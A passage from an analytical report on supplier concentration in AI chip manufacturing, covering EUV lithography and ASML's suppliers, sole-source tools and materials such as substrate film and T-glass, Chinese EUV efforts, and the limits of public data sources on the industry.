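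A further deal with SPIL, announced in November, could do more for packaging. Nvidia is providing billions of dollars for new lines in Taiwan that cover every step from interposer fabrication to final testing, which could let SPIL package accelerators without relying on TSMC for the interposer. The expansion should be complete by mid-2029, more than two and a half years after the announcement, which suggests that adding packaging capacity takes years even when a rich customer pays in advance.

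Competitors can't use the capacity that these deals reserve for Nvidia. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes the October deals as reserving capacity at nearly every stage of production. The November announcement goes further and describes some of the new capacity at SPIL and Kinsus as dedicated to Nvidia. If the suppliers would have built the same plants anyway, the deals mostly give Nvidia priority over other customers. If the prepayments made the plants possible, the deals add to the world's capacity, and Nvidia competes less for the rest.

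The second explanation seems likelier for the biggest expansions, since building for one industry's boom is a large risk for suppliers and a prepayment shifts part of it to the customer. But when Samsung Electro-Mechanics assigns existing production to Nvidia, another buyer may have to go without. AMD has responded with investments of its own. Wang (2026), in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*, reports that both companies have invested separately in suppliers, with substrates, packaging and testing as priorities. Smaller designers can't easily afford such investments.

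A planner protecting total output can't safely count reserved packaging capacity as a backup for the whole industry, because the companies haven't published what their contracts allow in an emergency. If Nvidia's processors stopped arriving, its dedicated packaging lines would be idle, and AMD or Google might want to use them. Nvidia might have the right to refuse, and even if it agreed, engineers would need months to qualify another company's product on those lines.

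## Assessing manufacturing tools and materials

Chip factories and packaging plants buy machines that last for decades and materials that they use up every day. Both groups include products with only one maker. A ranking by market share does not reflect that a factory can run for years without new machines but only weeks or months without a vital chemical.

### How an EUV machine works

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print depends on its light and its optics, by a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

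smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ covers the rest of the process. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. The best of them, called immersion machines, keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. If k₁ is 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometres in one exposure. For EUV machines, which use 13.5-nanometre light and have an aperture of 0.33, the formula gives about 12 nanometres. ASML's newest machines have an aperture of 0.55, which reduces this to about 7 nanometres.

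Light of this wavelength is very hard to produce in quantity. ASML makes it from molten tin. A generator shoots tiny droplets into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma of about 500,000 degrees, which gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second, so the droplets fly only 1.4 millimetres apart. A curved mirror, which Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* compares to the inside of a headlight, collects the light and sends it on.

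Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. After eleven reflections, roughly the number in a current machine, about 2% is left (0.7¹¹). If each mirror reflected 65%, less than 1% would be left, so a rival with such mirrors would need a light source more than twice as powerful to print at the same speed.

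This largely explains why ASML has no competitor in EUV machines. A new maker would have to master the droplets, the laser and the mirrors, and keep them working together around the clock. ASML introduced its main EUV platform in 2013 and shipped the first machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, after many years of research. Nikon built EUV prototypes but gave up. Nikon and Canon still compete with ASML in DUV machines, but neither sells an EUV machine.

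### One tier down: Zeiss, Trumpf and the light source

ASML buys about 80% of its bill of materials, by value, from suppliers. Its *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, counts 5,100 suppliers, of which about 900 provide parts and modules for its products. Neither number shows how many suppliers ASML couldn't replace. The company acknowledges that many parts come from one vendor or a few, especially in EUV, where paying two firms to develop the same part often makes no economic sense. Its policy in many cases is "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means that someone other than the supplier keeps the knowledge needed to make the part. ASML doesn't publish which parts this policy covers or how long a second firm would need to start making them.

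ASML is much more open about its dependence on Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company that supplies all its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics under an exclusive arrangement. Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can build. If Zeiss couldn't make optics for a prolonged period, ASML says it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Its DUV machines depend on Zeiss as well as its EUV ones, so they couldn't be counted on as a fallback if Zeiss were lost, though Nikon's and Canon's DUV machines would still be available.

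The drive laser comes from Trumpf, another German company. It amplifies a pulse of a few watts more than 10,000 times in five stages, to tens of kilowatts. TRUMPF (2025) announced a more powerful laser that has over 450,000 parts, weighs more than 20 tonnes and is due to enter series production in 2026. heise online's *Lithography systems* names both Zeiss and Trumpf as suppliers that limit how fast ASML can grow. However, the warning about single-source suppliers in ASML's annual report names only Zeiss, so a planner who relied on it alone would miss the laser.

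ASML makes the rest of the light source through Cymer, an American company. *Supply chain geometry*, an anonymous web page, reports that Cymer has been an ASML subsidiary since 2013 and that ASML has owned 24.9% of Zeiss SMT since 2017. Both facts are well documented elsewhere. Ownership makes Cymer unlikely to refuse to supply ASML, but it does not protect the supply from a fire. Because Cymer's work is American, it also helps bring ASML's machines within reach of US export law, even though ASML is Dutch.

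Some weak links may be even further down the supply chain. When China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, ASML was concerned about the magnets in its machines. It had begun preparing in early 2024 and reported no material effect on customers. China then suspended the restrictions until 10 November 2026, but ASML kept its precautions.

A delay at any of these suppliers would be hard to make up later. ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. It counts a machine when it books the revenue, which can be some time after delivery because it finishes testing some machines at the customer's factory. Four of the 48 were 0.55-aperture machines for customers' research. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard 0.33-aperture machines at around 65 for 2026. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% in 2028. By October, planned capacity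 was expected to fall short of customers' demand in both years, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). At 65 machines a year, a three-month gap in the supply of mirrors would hold back about 16, and ASML would have no spare capacity to catch up.

### What stops after a month, a year and five years

Akimitsu's index of 10,000 for EUV lithography doesn't show how the damage from losing ASML would grow over time.

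ASML's yearly figures add up to roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025, and 65 more in 2026 would make 365. If deliveries stopped at the start of 2027, chipmakers would miss out on the roughly 85 machines ASML had planned to deliver that year and the 110 a year planned from 2028. They would have 2% fewer machines than planned after a month, 19% fewer after a year, and 59% fewer after five years. They would still print as many wafers as before, but far fewer than they had expected to need.

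Losing parts and service would be worse, because it would affect machines already in use. Engineers have to clean or replace the collecting mirror as tin builds up on it, and the droplet generator also wears out. Zeiss makes the collecting mirrors too, so losing Zeiss would slowly reduce current production as well as growth.

The table below compares both losses with the loss of the insulating film in chip substrates, which comes almost entirely from one company. The table uses invented assumptions. For parts and service, the assumption is that 5% of the machines still running break down for good each month. For the film, the assumptions are that stocks last two months, that other suppliers have 5% of the market and can't expand in the first year, and that they can meet all demand after three years.

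| What is lost | Missing after one month | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | 2% of planned capacity | 19% | 59% |
| Parts and service for installed EUV machines | 5% of installed capacity | 46% | 95% |
| Insulating film | Nothing | 95% of supply | Nothing |

Losing the film is the least urgent of the three losses after a month, by far the worst after a year, and harmless again after five years. Losing new EUV machines matters least after a year but is serious after five. A single ranking can't show these changes, so a planner should make one for each period, or at least state which period a ranking covers.

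Even three dates can miss a shortage that falls between them. Suppose one of four equal suppliers of a chemical stopped, stocks lasted three months, and the other suppliers took nine months to fill the gap. Buyers would lose a quarter of their supply for six months, but all three columns would still read "nothing". Adding up the lost output over the whole period, as the formula based on time to recover and time to survive does, would include this loss.

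The percentages in the table are also shares of total supply, not of AI accelerator production. If nearly half of all EUV capacity disappeared, accelerator designers could outbid phone makers for much of what remained, but losing 95% of the film would leave very little for anyone to buy.

The 5% breakdown rate may well be too pessimistic. About 95% of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, although most are older and simpler than EUV machines. ASML reuses 90% of the parts returned by customers and its own factories, so its engineers could repair many parts if a supplier stopped delivering them. ASML also tells investors that customers might do more of the servicing themselves or hire someone else, which could reduce its revenue but would make the chip supply less fragile.

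Public accounts don't show how much servicing the machines need. ASML earned €3.29 billion from its installed machines in the third quarter of 2026, but this figure combines repairs with upgrades that increase output. Upgrades could partly offset a loss of new machines for a while. ASML's current standard EUV model prints 220 wafers an hour at full specification, compared with 160 for its predecessor, and engineers have been upgrading earlier deliveries of the current model to reach 220.

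Governments can restrict service separately from sales. US rules already limit the support that Americans may give to advanced chip factories in China, even for equipment made elsewhere. A planner for a Chinese chipmaker should therefore list service as a separate node.

### Other tools with one or two makers

Several less famous machines have almost as few suppliers as EUV lithography machines. The best-known market share figures mostly come from the makers or from investment analysts, and each covers a slightly different market.

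| Tool | Main maker | Usual share figure | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV mask inspection | Lasertec (Japan) | About 100% of machines that inspect with EUV light; company claim | Slower or less direct inspection with KLA's machines |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | About 90%, and nearly 100% for EUV; company claim | Screen (Japan), Semes (South Korea), or dry resist from Lam Research |
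| Multi-beam mask writing | IMS (Austria) | Large majority; analysts | NuFlare (Japan) |
| HBM stacking | Hanmi (South Korea) | Large majority for recent HBM; company and analysts | Hanwha Semitech, ASMPT, Semes |
| Wafer thinning | Disco (Japan) | Roughly 70–80%; analysts | Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) |
| Chip testing | Advantest (Japan) | Over half; company estimate | Teradyne (United States) |

A defect on a mask appears on every chip the mask prints. Lasertec's machine inspects the mask with the same kind of light the lithography machine uses, so it can find defects beneath the mask's surface. Without it, a mask shop could use KLA's machines, which work with longer-wavelength light or with electrons, or print a test wafer and inspect that. These alternatives are slower or miss more defects, so losing Lasertec's machines would delay new chip designs and probably lower yields. Manufacturers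 could mostly keep making chips already in production with their existing masks.

A coating machine failure has a more immediate effect. The machine, or coater, spreads light-sensitive material called resist over the wafer and develops the pattern after exposure. Factories connect it directly to the lithography machine because EUV resist changes if it is left too long, so if the coater breaks down, the EUV machine sits idle. A new EUV machine also adds no output until its coater arrives, so a planner who counts only ASML's deliveries may overestimate growth.

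Mask writers draw the pattern on each mask with electron beams. The newest use more than 250,000 beams at once, because a single beam would take far too long to draw an advanced EUV mask. In 2023 Intel, which owned nearly all of the mask-writer maker IMS, sold stakes to the investment firm Bain Capital and to TSMC but kept the majority. TSMC relied on a toolmaker that its competitor controlled, which may be one reason it wanted a share.

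A second supplier can appear quickly when a buyer wants one, as happened with the machines used to stack HBM. SK Hynix had relied almost entirely on Hanmi for these machines, which press memory dies together under heat, but in March 2025 it ordered similar ones from Hanwha Semitech. Korean newspapers then reported that Hanmi had withdrawn service engineers from SK Hynix's factories and asked for higher prices. SK Hynix kept producing, so the dispute did no visible harm to supply, but it suggests that a toolmaker can put pressure on a customer long after the sale.

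Testers are also hard to swap, because engineers write a test program for one maker's machine, and converting it for another's can take months. The two large suppliers, Advantest and Teradyne, both have long experience with large processors, so an accelerator designer that had prepared programs for both could switch fairly easily. Without that preparation, the designer would depend on one supplier until it had converted its programs.

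Accelerator production would not stop at once if any one of these toolmakers failed to deliver new machines. The factories already have machines from each supplier in operation, and most would probably run for months with the spare parts on hand. For current output, planners should pay more attention to who can repair the machines than to who sells them.

### Resist, mask blanks, film and glass

Material suppliers rarely publish how long qualification takes, so the times below are rough industry estimates. They are for a new supplier that already has a product and a factory.

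| Material | Main suppliers and share | Quality of the figure | Alternatives | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV resist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm; Japanese firms about 90% | Weak: often covers all advanced resists | Dongjin Semichem, DuPont, Lam's dry resist | 1–2½ years |
| EUV mask blanks | Hoya and AGC, nearly all | Fair for the pair, weak for each | South Korean and other entrants | 1–2 years |
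| Substrate insulating film | Ajinomoto, over 95% | Company claim, widely repeated | Sekisui Chemical and smaller makers | 1–2 years |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo, about 90% | Press and analysts; definitions vary | Taiwanese and Chinese glassmakers | About 1 year, plus 1–2 for a new furnace |

**EUV resist.** Japan has four large suppliers, but a factory may have only one approved resist for a given layer of a chip, because chipmakers choose a resist for each layer and adjust exposure, baking and etching to suit it. Japan's 90% share is therefore a poor guide to the effect of losing one company. A fund backed by the Japanese government bought JSR, one of the suppliers, in 2024, partly because of its importance to chipmaking.

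Resist is difficult to stockpile because it usually lasts only six months to a year in cool storage. Time to survive is therefore short even for a chipmaker that can afford to buy a lot. Qualification can also be slow. Dongjin Semichem, a South Korean company that already made other resists, stepped up its EUV work in 2019 and passed Samsung's tests in December 2021.

Lam's dry resist could reduce dependence on both Tokyo Electron's coaters and the Japanese resist makers. Lam's machine deposits the resist from a gas, so the factory needs neither liquid resist nor a conventional coater. In January 2025 Lam announced that a leading memory maker had chosen the process for production. That customer now has an alternative to those suppliers, but it has to rely on Lam for the machine and on Lam's partners for the chemicals.

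A mask blank is a plate of very stable glass covered with dozens of thin layers that reflect EUV light, on which the mask shop writes the pattern. One mask can print many thousands of wafers, so a factory uses few blanks per chip, and blanks can be stored far longer than resist. If both suppliers stopped, factories could keep making existing chips until their masks wore out, but designers couldn't bring out new chips. Blanks therefore fall between machines and consumables in urgency.

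Hoya and AGC both need Lasertec's machines to find defects in the blanks, and by most accounts both use machines from the American company Veeco to deposit the reflecting layers. Buying from both protects a mask shop against trouble at either one, but not against a shortage of these machines when the suppliers want to expand.

**Insulating film.** The substrate under a processor has many layers of copper wiring, separated by thin films of resin. The seasoning maker Ajinomoto developed the usual film in the 1990s, and nearly every high-performance processor now uses it. Ajinomoto puts the share at over 95%, and no substrate maker seems to dispute that figure.

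Large accelerators use much more film than PC processors. For illustration, a PC processor might have a 40-millimetre square substrate with 8 layers of film, and an accelerator an 80-millimetre square one with 18. The accelerator would then need nine times as much film, plus more to make up for its larger number of defective substrates. The film is cheap enough to stockpile, but it must be kept cold and has a limited life, so a reserve can cover months at most.

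Sekisui Chemical sells a competing film. Substrate makers would have to check that the film sticks to the copper, survives repeated heating and doesn't bend the finished package. Their customers would then have to retest the packages. This work is routine, and a well-funded buyer could do most of it before any emergency. Building enough capacity would probably be harder, since a supplier with a few per cent of the market would have to grow about twentyfold.

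**Glass cloth.** Woven glass in the core of a substrate keeps the substrate flat. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree of warming, Nittobo's T-glass by about 2.8 and ordinary glass cloth by about 5.6. Across an 80-millimetre package heated by 200 degrees, T-glass would expand only 3 micrometres more than the silicon. Ordinary glass would expand 48 micrometres more, which exceeds the spacing between many of the solder bumps above it.

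T-glass was already in short supply in 2025, when makers of substrate materials warned customers of delays. Nittobo responded with new furnaces and looms, which it expected to start using around 2027. Taiwanese and Chinese companies are selling or developing similar glass. But a glassmaker can't produce low-expansion glass just by changing the recipe in an existing furnace, because it melts at a higher temperature and needs different equipment. In a partial shortage, substrate makers could use ordinary cloth for smaller chips and save T-glass for accelerators.

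Nvidia has tried to spread its substrate supply across Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which are based in three countries. Yet all of them buy Ajinomoto's film, and their most advanced substrates generally use Nittobo's glass. Adding the third company protected Nvidia against trouble at the other two, but a loss of Ajinomoto's film would stop all three.

Intel and others are developing substrates with a solid glass core in place of woven cloth, which would reduce the need for T-glass. But manufacturers would still put layers of wiring on both sides of the glass, and current designs separate those layers with much the same film as existing substrates, so glass cores would do little to reduce dependence on Ajinomoto.

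Among these materials, the film should rank first for a planner concerned with the next year. It has the fewest qualified alternatives and a limited shelf life, and every large accelerator needs it. T-glass is a close second. A shortage of EUV resist could do as much damage, but it would more likely begin at one supplier and affect some layers at some factories. Mask blanks matter more over two or three years than within one. This ranking rests on judgement about stocks and replacement times. Ajinomoto's share of the film market is higher than Nittobo's share of the T-glass market, but T-glass would rank above the film if substrate makers turned out to hold six months' stock of film and only one month's stock of glass.

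### How close the substitutes for EUV machines are

China has the strongest reason to build its own EUV machine. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype 15-watt light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) relays the company's claim that 90% of the source is Chinese and puts mass production three to five years away. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in 2025 and, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, sees a clear path to 1,500 watts. ASML's current machines print 220 wafers an hour with about 500 watts and would print around ten with a 15-watt source.

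Besides more power, China would also need mirrors as good as Zeiss's and a complete machine that runs reliably. The specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its export restrictions are pointless. He points out that a South Korean company, Esol, could also truthfully say it had built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that this would mean little for commercial production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that a separate Chinese EUV prototype had produced no chips as of August.

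The ten-year figure is an expert guess, and the Chinese government may accept a slow, expensive machine that no commercial chipmaker would buy. Such a machine could matter a good deal to Huawei, but it would add almost nothing to world output, so planners worried about losing ASML can ignore it for this decade.

Chinese DUV machines are closer to practical use. Ahn told Jo that he had not yet heard of an earlier Chinese DUV machine in mass production. But in July, Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China had begun producing immersion machines for limited commercial use. According to James, the planned output is five a year, compared with ASML's 130. ASML's expansion for 2027 alone would add 39. Five machines a year could help replace some of SMIC's older equipment, but at that rate China would need more than two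 decades to match one year of ASML's production.

Several companies outside China are trying other approaches:

- xLight, an American start-up, wants to make EUV light with a particle accelerator instead of tin droplets. The US government agreed in December 2025 to invest up to $150 million in it, and the company hopes to have a prototype by 2028.
- Substrate, another American start-up, plans to print chips with X-rays, also from an accelerator, and to run its own factories. It has shown test patterns but no commercial processors.
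- Canon sells a machine that stamps the pattern into the resist like a seal in wax. It needs no EUV light, but defects and alignment between layers have so far kept it out of the production of advanced processors.

Canon's is the only one that chipmakers can order today. Substrate's plan would bypass ASML altogether if it worked, so it would also take the longest to prove. A new factory would need a new resist, new masks and designs adapted to the process, and customers would test its chips for a long time before they moved production of an accelerator there.

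xLight is likelier to fit into existing factories, because it intends to supply light to ASML's machines. It would remove the need for Trumpf's laser and the tin droplets, but chipmakers would depend on ASML and Zeiss as much as before. The company has said that one accelerator could feed up to 20 lithography machines. That might save money and increase output, but if the accelerator broke down, all 20 would stop, so the factory would need a spare to avoid creating a new single point of failure.

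## Judging what public data can show about supplier concentration

A planner who wants firmer evidence than the market share figures from toolmakers and analysts can turn to factory databases, customs records, company accounts and commercial research. Some contain counts, others contain mostly estimates, and all omit suppliers that matter for AI chips.

### Fab databases

The most thorough public count of chip factories, or fabs, is *The chip landscape*, published in late 2025 by the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries. It covers 1,433 plants: 1,326 in production, 53 under construction and 54 planned. China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States have nearly 90% of the world's capacity, and ten companies have about half.

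Capacity here means the largest number of wafers a plant can start in a month, converted to the equivalent number of 8-inch wafers. It doesn't account for how many chips fit on a wafer or how many of them work, so two plants with equal capacity could produce very different numbers of accelerators.

The OECD bought most of its data from the trade association SEMI and the research company TechInsights, then checked them against company reports, interviews and news. SEMI's data date from the third quarter of 2025, but TechInsights' two datasets date from September 2024 and 2023. The OECD found that the sellers disagreed with each other, and with the chipmakers' own websites, about which processes companies run, most clearly in the case of Samsung's foundry business.

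| Where the list comes from | Samsung's logic processes, in nanometres |
|---|---|
| Samsung's website | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14, 28, 70, 90, 130, 180 |
| SEMI | 3, 8, 9, 11, 28 |
| TechInsights | 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 65 |

Only the 3- and 28-nanometre processes appear in all three lists. For the American foundry GlobalFoundries, SEMI leaves out three processes that the company offers and adds two that it doesn't. One of the two is a 9-nanometre process, although the finest on GlobalFoundries' own list is 12 nanometres. A researcher who searched SEMI's data for plants below 10 nanometres could therefore credit GlobalFoundries with advanced capacity it doesn't have.

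SEMI also records one process per plant, often the finest, while TechInsights may list four for the same plant and estimate how many wafers each one accounts for. Suppose a plant starts 100,000 wafers a month, but only 30,000 of them at 3 nanometres. Recording the whole plant as a 3-nanometre one would make its 3-nanometre capacity look more than three times as large as it is. The OECD accepts that such data tend to overstate capacity for the finest processes. A planner looking for a backup to TSMC could therefore easily overestimate Samsung's capacity for those processes.

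Sorting plants into broad nanometre ranges avoids some of these disagreements but can group together plants that make different kinds of chips. The OECD notes that most of the capacity between 6 and 22 nanometres belongs to memory plants, which can't make processors.

None of the capacity figures comes with a margin of error. The data sellers fill gaps with informed guesses, and the OECD judged that confidence intervals would mean little for such estimates. It also thinks China probably has more capacity than the figures show. Chinese chipmakers have little reason to publicise new plants while other governments complain about overcapacity, and the data sellers have sometimes added a Chinese plant only after journalists reported it.

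Plans for new plants are even less certain. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) forecast that Europe and Japan would together have about 12% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres by 2032. Its list of new plants included one that Intel had announced for Magdeburg, Germany, which the OECD now cites as an example of a project that seemed likely to open but then stalled.

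The OECD's contracts with the data sellers don't let it disclose information about individual firms, so it publishes totals by economy. Those totals don't identify suppliers or sites, which anyone looking for single points of failure needs to know. A planner who can afford the databases can look up individual plants, but may not be able to show anyone else the evidence for a ranking.

The bigger limitation for AI chips is that the study covers only wafer fabrication, so it has no data on design software, CoWoS packaging, EUV machines or substrate film. It counts memory wafers but doesn't show how many become HBM. The OECD hopes to add packaging and equipment later. It also warns that comparisons of wafer capacity alone are becoming less useful, because a designer who relies on one foundry for both fabrication and packaging finds it harder to switch to another.

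### Customs records

Customs statistics are free, cover nearly every country and go back decades. Officials classify goods with the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of each code are shared across countries. Each country then adds its own digits, which don't match those used elsewhere.

Six-digit trade codes group HBM stacks with the memory in cheap phones, and EUV machines with much simpler chipmaking equipment. Accelerators often cross borders on circuit boards or inside servers, so officials record them as computer parts or computers. Published totals also aren't broken down by manufacturer.

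Trade data may point to the wrong country. US officials generally treat the place where a chip was packaged as its origin. A processor fabricated in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia therefore counts as a Malaysian product, although losing the Taiwanese factory would stop its production.

Downloads and licences hardly appear in public data. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, mapped the journey of a typical phone processor and had to draw the software and licensed designs as "intangible flows". Governments collect figures on licence fees, but in broad categories, and companies often receive the fees through subsidiaries in low-tax countries.

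Trade totals also need careful reading. Varas and colleagues found that world trade in chips was $1.7 trillion in 2019, over four times the value of chip sales, but they added exports and imports together, which counts each border crossing twice. Halving the total gives about $850 billion, or roughly twice the value of sales. Varas and colleagues also warn that countries' reports of the same trade differ widely.

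NSDPI's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) shows what researchers can still learn from these records. NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, matched 18 chipmaking materials to six-digit codes and collected almost 80,000 records of countries' yearly exports. For 13 commodities, more than half of world trade came from a single country in at least one of the previous ten years. The researchers could also track concentration over time. China accounted for about three-quarters of rare-earth exports by value in most years, while exports of germanium, iridium and phosphorus generally became less concentrated.

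These findings are useful for deciding which materials to investigate, but the codes distort many of them:

- Photoresist shares a code with other photographic chemicals, so the figures understate Japan's position.
- Gallium shares its codes with metals such as indium and niobium.
- Neon, krypton and xenon share one code. The United States was the top exporter under it, although factories in Mariupol, Ukraine, had made most of the world's neon.
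- Germanium metal used to have its own code. NSDPI dropped that code because it showed no trade after 2018, but germanium also appears in the description of one of the mixed codes used for gallium, so the trade had probably moved there.

Trade usually looked less concentrated than mining, because materials pass through several countries on their way to a factory. For instance, Turkey dominates boron mining, but the United States leads exports of refined borax. Exports of a material can therefore have a low HHI even if they depend on one mine or refinery earlier in the supply chain.

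The Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry* used similar data to rank American dependencies and concluded that the vulnerability comes less from where chips are made than from how few countries supply the inputs. The United States bought at least half of its imports from one country for 30 of the 69 goods used early in chipmaking, such as platinum from South Africa and sulphuric acid from Canada. None of the 15 categories of finished products was that concentrated.

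This is probably backwards for AI chips. Broad categories of finished chips mix accelerators with parts that many countries make, so the average doesn't show the dependence on TSMC. Some of the 30 inputs may be easy to replace. Sulphuric acid, for example, is a bulk industrial chemical, and its customs code doesn't separate out the extremely pure version that a chip factory needs. Import shares can't show whether buyers chose Canadian acid for its price or had no alternative.

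More detailed trade codes do help in some cases. EconPol's *Mutual Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* separated 75 types of chip and found that the leading exporter varied by type. South Korea has a national code for memory made of several chips in one package, and analysts use its exports to Taiwan under that code as a rough guide to HBM deliveries. The figures come out monthly, so a sudden fall could signal trouble well before the memory makers reported their results, but it wouldn't show whether SK Hynix or Samsung had shipped less.

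### Company filings

Company accounts are one of the few public sources that can link two particular firms. Under American and international accounting rules, a listed company must report how much revenue it gets from any customer that provides 10% or more of its total, but it doesn't have to name the customer. For the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia reported that two direct customers provided 23% and 16% of its revenue, and called them Customer A and Customer B. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers and distributors, so even their names might not have revealed who would use the chips.

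The US Securities and Exchange Commission used to require companies to name a large customer if losing it would seriously harm the business. It relaxed that rule in 2020, so companies now have more freedom to describe their dependence on a customer without naming it. Japanese companies usually name their largest customers, so outsiders can see that the mask-inspection company Lasertec relies on a handful of chipmakers.

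Rules about suppliers are weaker. American companies have to warn investors of material risks, but they decide which suppliers are important enough to mention. Taiwanese companies must list any supplier that accounts for at least 10% of their purchases, though they can use a code name if a contract requires secrecy. TSMC goes further and names its main suppliers of wafers, chemicals and resist in its annual report. But it doesn't disclose there whose resist it uses for each layer of each chip, and a planner would need that to know whether another supplier could take over.

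The 10% threshold also misses many cheap inputs, such as a chemical that makes up 0.1% of a foundry's purchases. The chemical's maker might report the foundry as a large customer, but only if the maker is listed and the foundry's orders are a large enough share of its sales. Ajinomoto is listed, but substrate film is a small part of its business, which is mainly food. The laser maker Trumpf is family-owned and unlisted.

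Companies rarely name suppliers beyond tier 1 because they often don't know who those suppliers are. A tier-1 supplier has good reason to keep its own sources secret, since the customer could buy from them directly or learn enough about costs to demand a lower price. Smelters are a notable exception, because US law requires companies whose products contain tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to investigate whether the metal financed armed groups in central Africa. Many of these companies publish long lists of the smelters that supplied it, which can be several tiers away. The lists show that companies can trace materials that far when a law requires it, but they cover only four metals and don't include how much came from each smelter.

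Nvidia and many other companies divide the inventory in their accounts into raw materials, unfinished goods and finished goods, and an analyst can roughly estimate how many weeks of sales the total would cover. But the estimate doesn't show how much of each input a company holds. Suppose a manufacturer spends $10 billion a year on production and 0.1% of that on one chemical. Six months' supply would cost $5 million. If the manufacturer held $2 billion of inventory, nobody could tell from the accounts whether it had six months' supply of the chemical or none.

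Financial-data companies such as Bloomberg and FactSet search filings, press releases and company websites for supplier relationships and sell the results. Their databases cover tens of thousands of companies and save months of reading. Coverage is best for listed companies, because they publish the most, and worst for small private firms. The databases can also still list a relationship after the contract has ended, and some of the amounts they report for relationships are estimates. A planner considering a subscription could test the database on a dozen relationships already known from other sources, such as TSMC's work on SK Hynix's base dies.

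Some companies sell records of individual shipments, which often name both the sender and the recipient. The American records come from cargo ship manifests. They cover heavy goods well, but chips, HBM and urgent spare parts mostly travel by air, and the US government doesn't publish air manifests. Importers can also ask the government to withhold their names from the ship manifests.

### Market-research shares and Georgetown's dataset

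Where official data are missing, most public rankings depend on market-research firms. Akimitsu takes market shares for design software and packaging from TrendForce, for memory from Counterpoint Research and for chipmaking equipment from Yole. These firms combine company accounts with interviews and their own estimates. They generally sell the full data and publish only the headline share, so outsiders can't check how they defined the market or filled gaps in the data.

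How a market is defined can greatly change how concentrated it appears. Akimitsu gives the top three design-software companies 74% of their market, while Kundojjala and colleagues give them over 85%. Both could be right, since one market may include licensed circuit blocks or services that the other leaves out. Splitting each percentage among the three companies in proportion to their 2025 revenues gives an HHI of about 2,200 in the first case and 2,900 in the second, a difference due only to the size of the market assumed.

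Revenue shares can also differ greatly from shares of physical output. According to News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026), GlobalFoundries shipped the equivalent of 2.3 million 12-inch wafers in 2025, about 15% of TSMC's 15 million. Its revenue was less than 6% of TSMC's, because TSMC's advanced wafers cost far more. GlobalFoundries couldn't replace TSMC for accelerators, but neither ratio is much evidence of that.

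Akimitsu deals with uneven quality by giving each figure one of four grades. A "measured" figure comes from a primary count or an official statistic, and a "derived" one is calculated from measured figures. A "modeled" figure is a documented estimate with stated assumptions. A "proxy" stands in for something nobody measures directly, as cloud revenue does for computing capacity. This is better than treating every share as equally reliable, but the grades cover only the method behind a figure, so a measured figure can still be old.

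Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology publishes a free dataset that covers much more of the chain than the OECD's study. It lists the steps, tools, materials and software used to make advanced logic chips, with the main companies and countries that supply each. It gives some suppliers' shares as percentages and lists others only as minor. A newcomer could use it to draw a first map of the chain in an afternoon.

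The dataset's main drawbacks are its age and scope. Researchers compiled it by hand, largely from a 2021 Georgetown study, and the first release relied mostly on 2019 market shares. They have updated it irregularly, so users have to check the year of each entry. They built it around logic chips, so it is a poor guide to HBM. Like the other sources, it has no figures for stocks or qualification times.

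Several sources that agree may also share one origin. The OECD's study, Varas et al. and Varadarajan et al. all use SEMI's factory data, so if SEMI has misclassified a plant, all three could repeat the error. Researchers can also introduce mistakes when they copy from one another. NSDPI states that JSR and Shin-Etsu have 90% of the market for lithography machines. Both are chemical companies, and the figure probably refers to the market for a type of photoresist.

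### Where the 92% figure comes from

One of the best-known statistics about chips is that Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced ones. It comes from a 2021 study by Varas and colleagues, which the Boston Consulting Group produced with the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip companies' trade body. They used SEMI's data to divide the world's installed capacity by plant location, and put 92% of the 2019 capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and 8% in South Korea. These chips accounted for only 2% of the world's chipmaking capacity.

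The study's summary calls these locations "single points of failure". The term is reasonable for Taiwan, but losing South Korea would have removed only 8% of the capacity in question.

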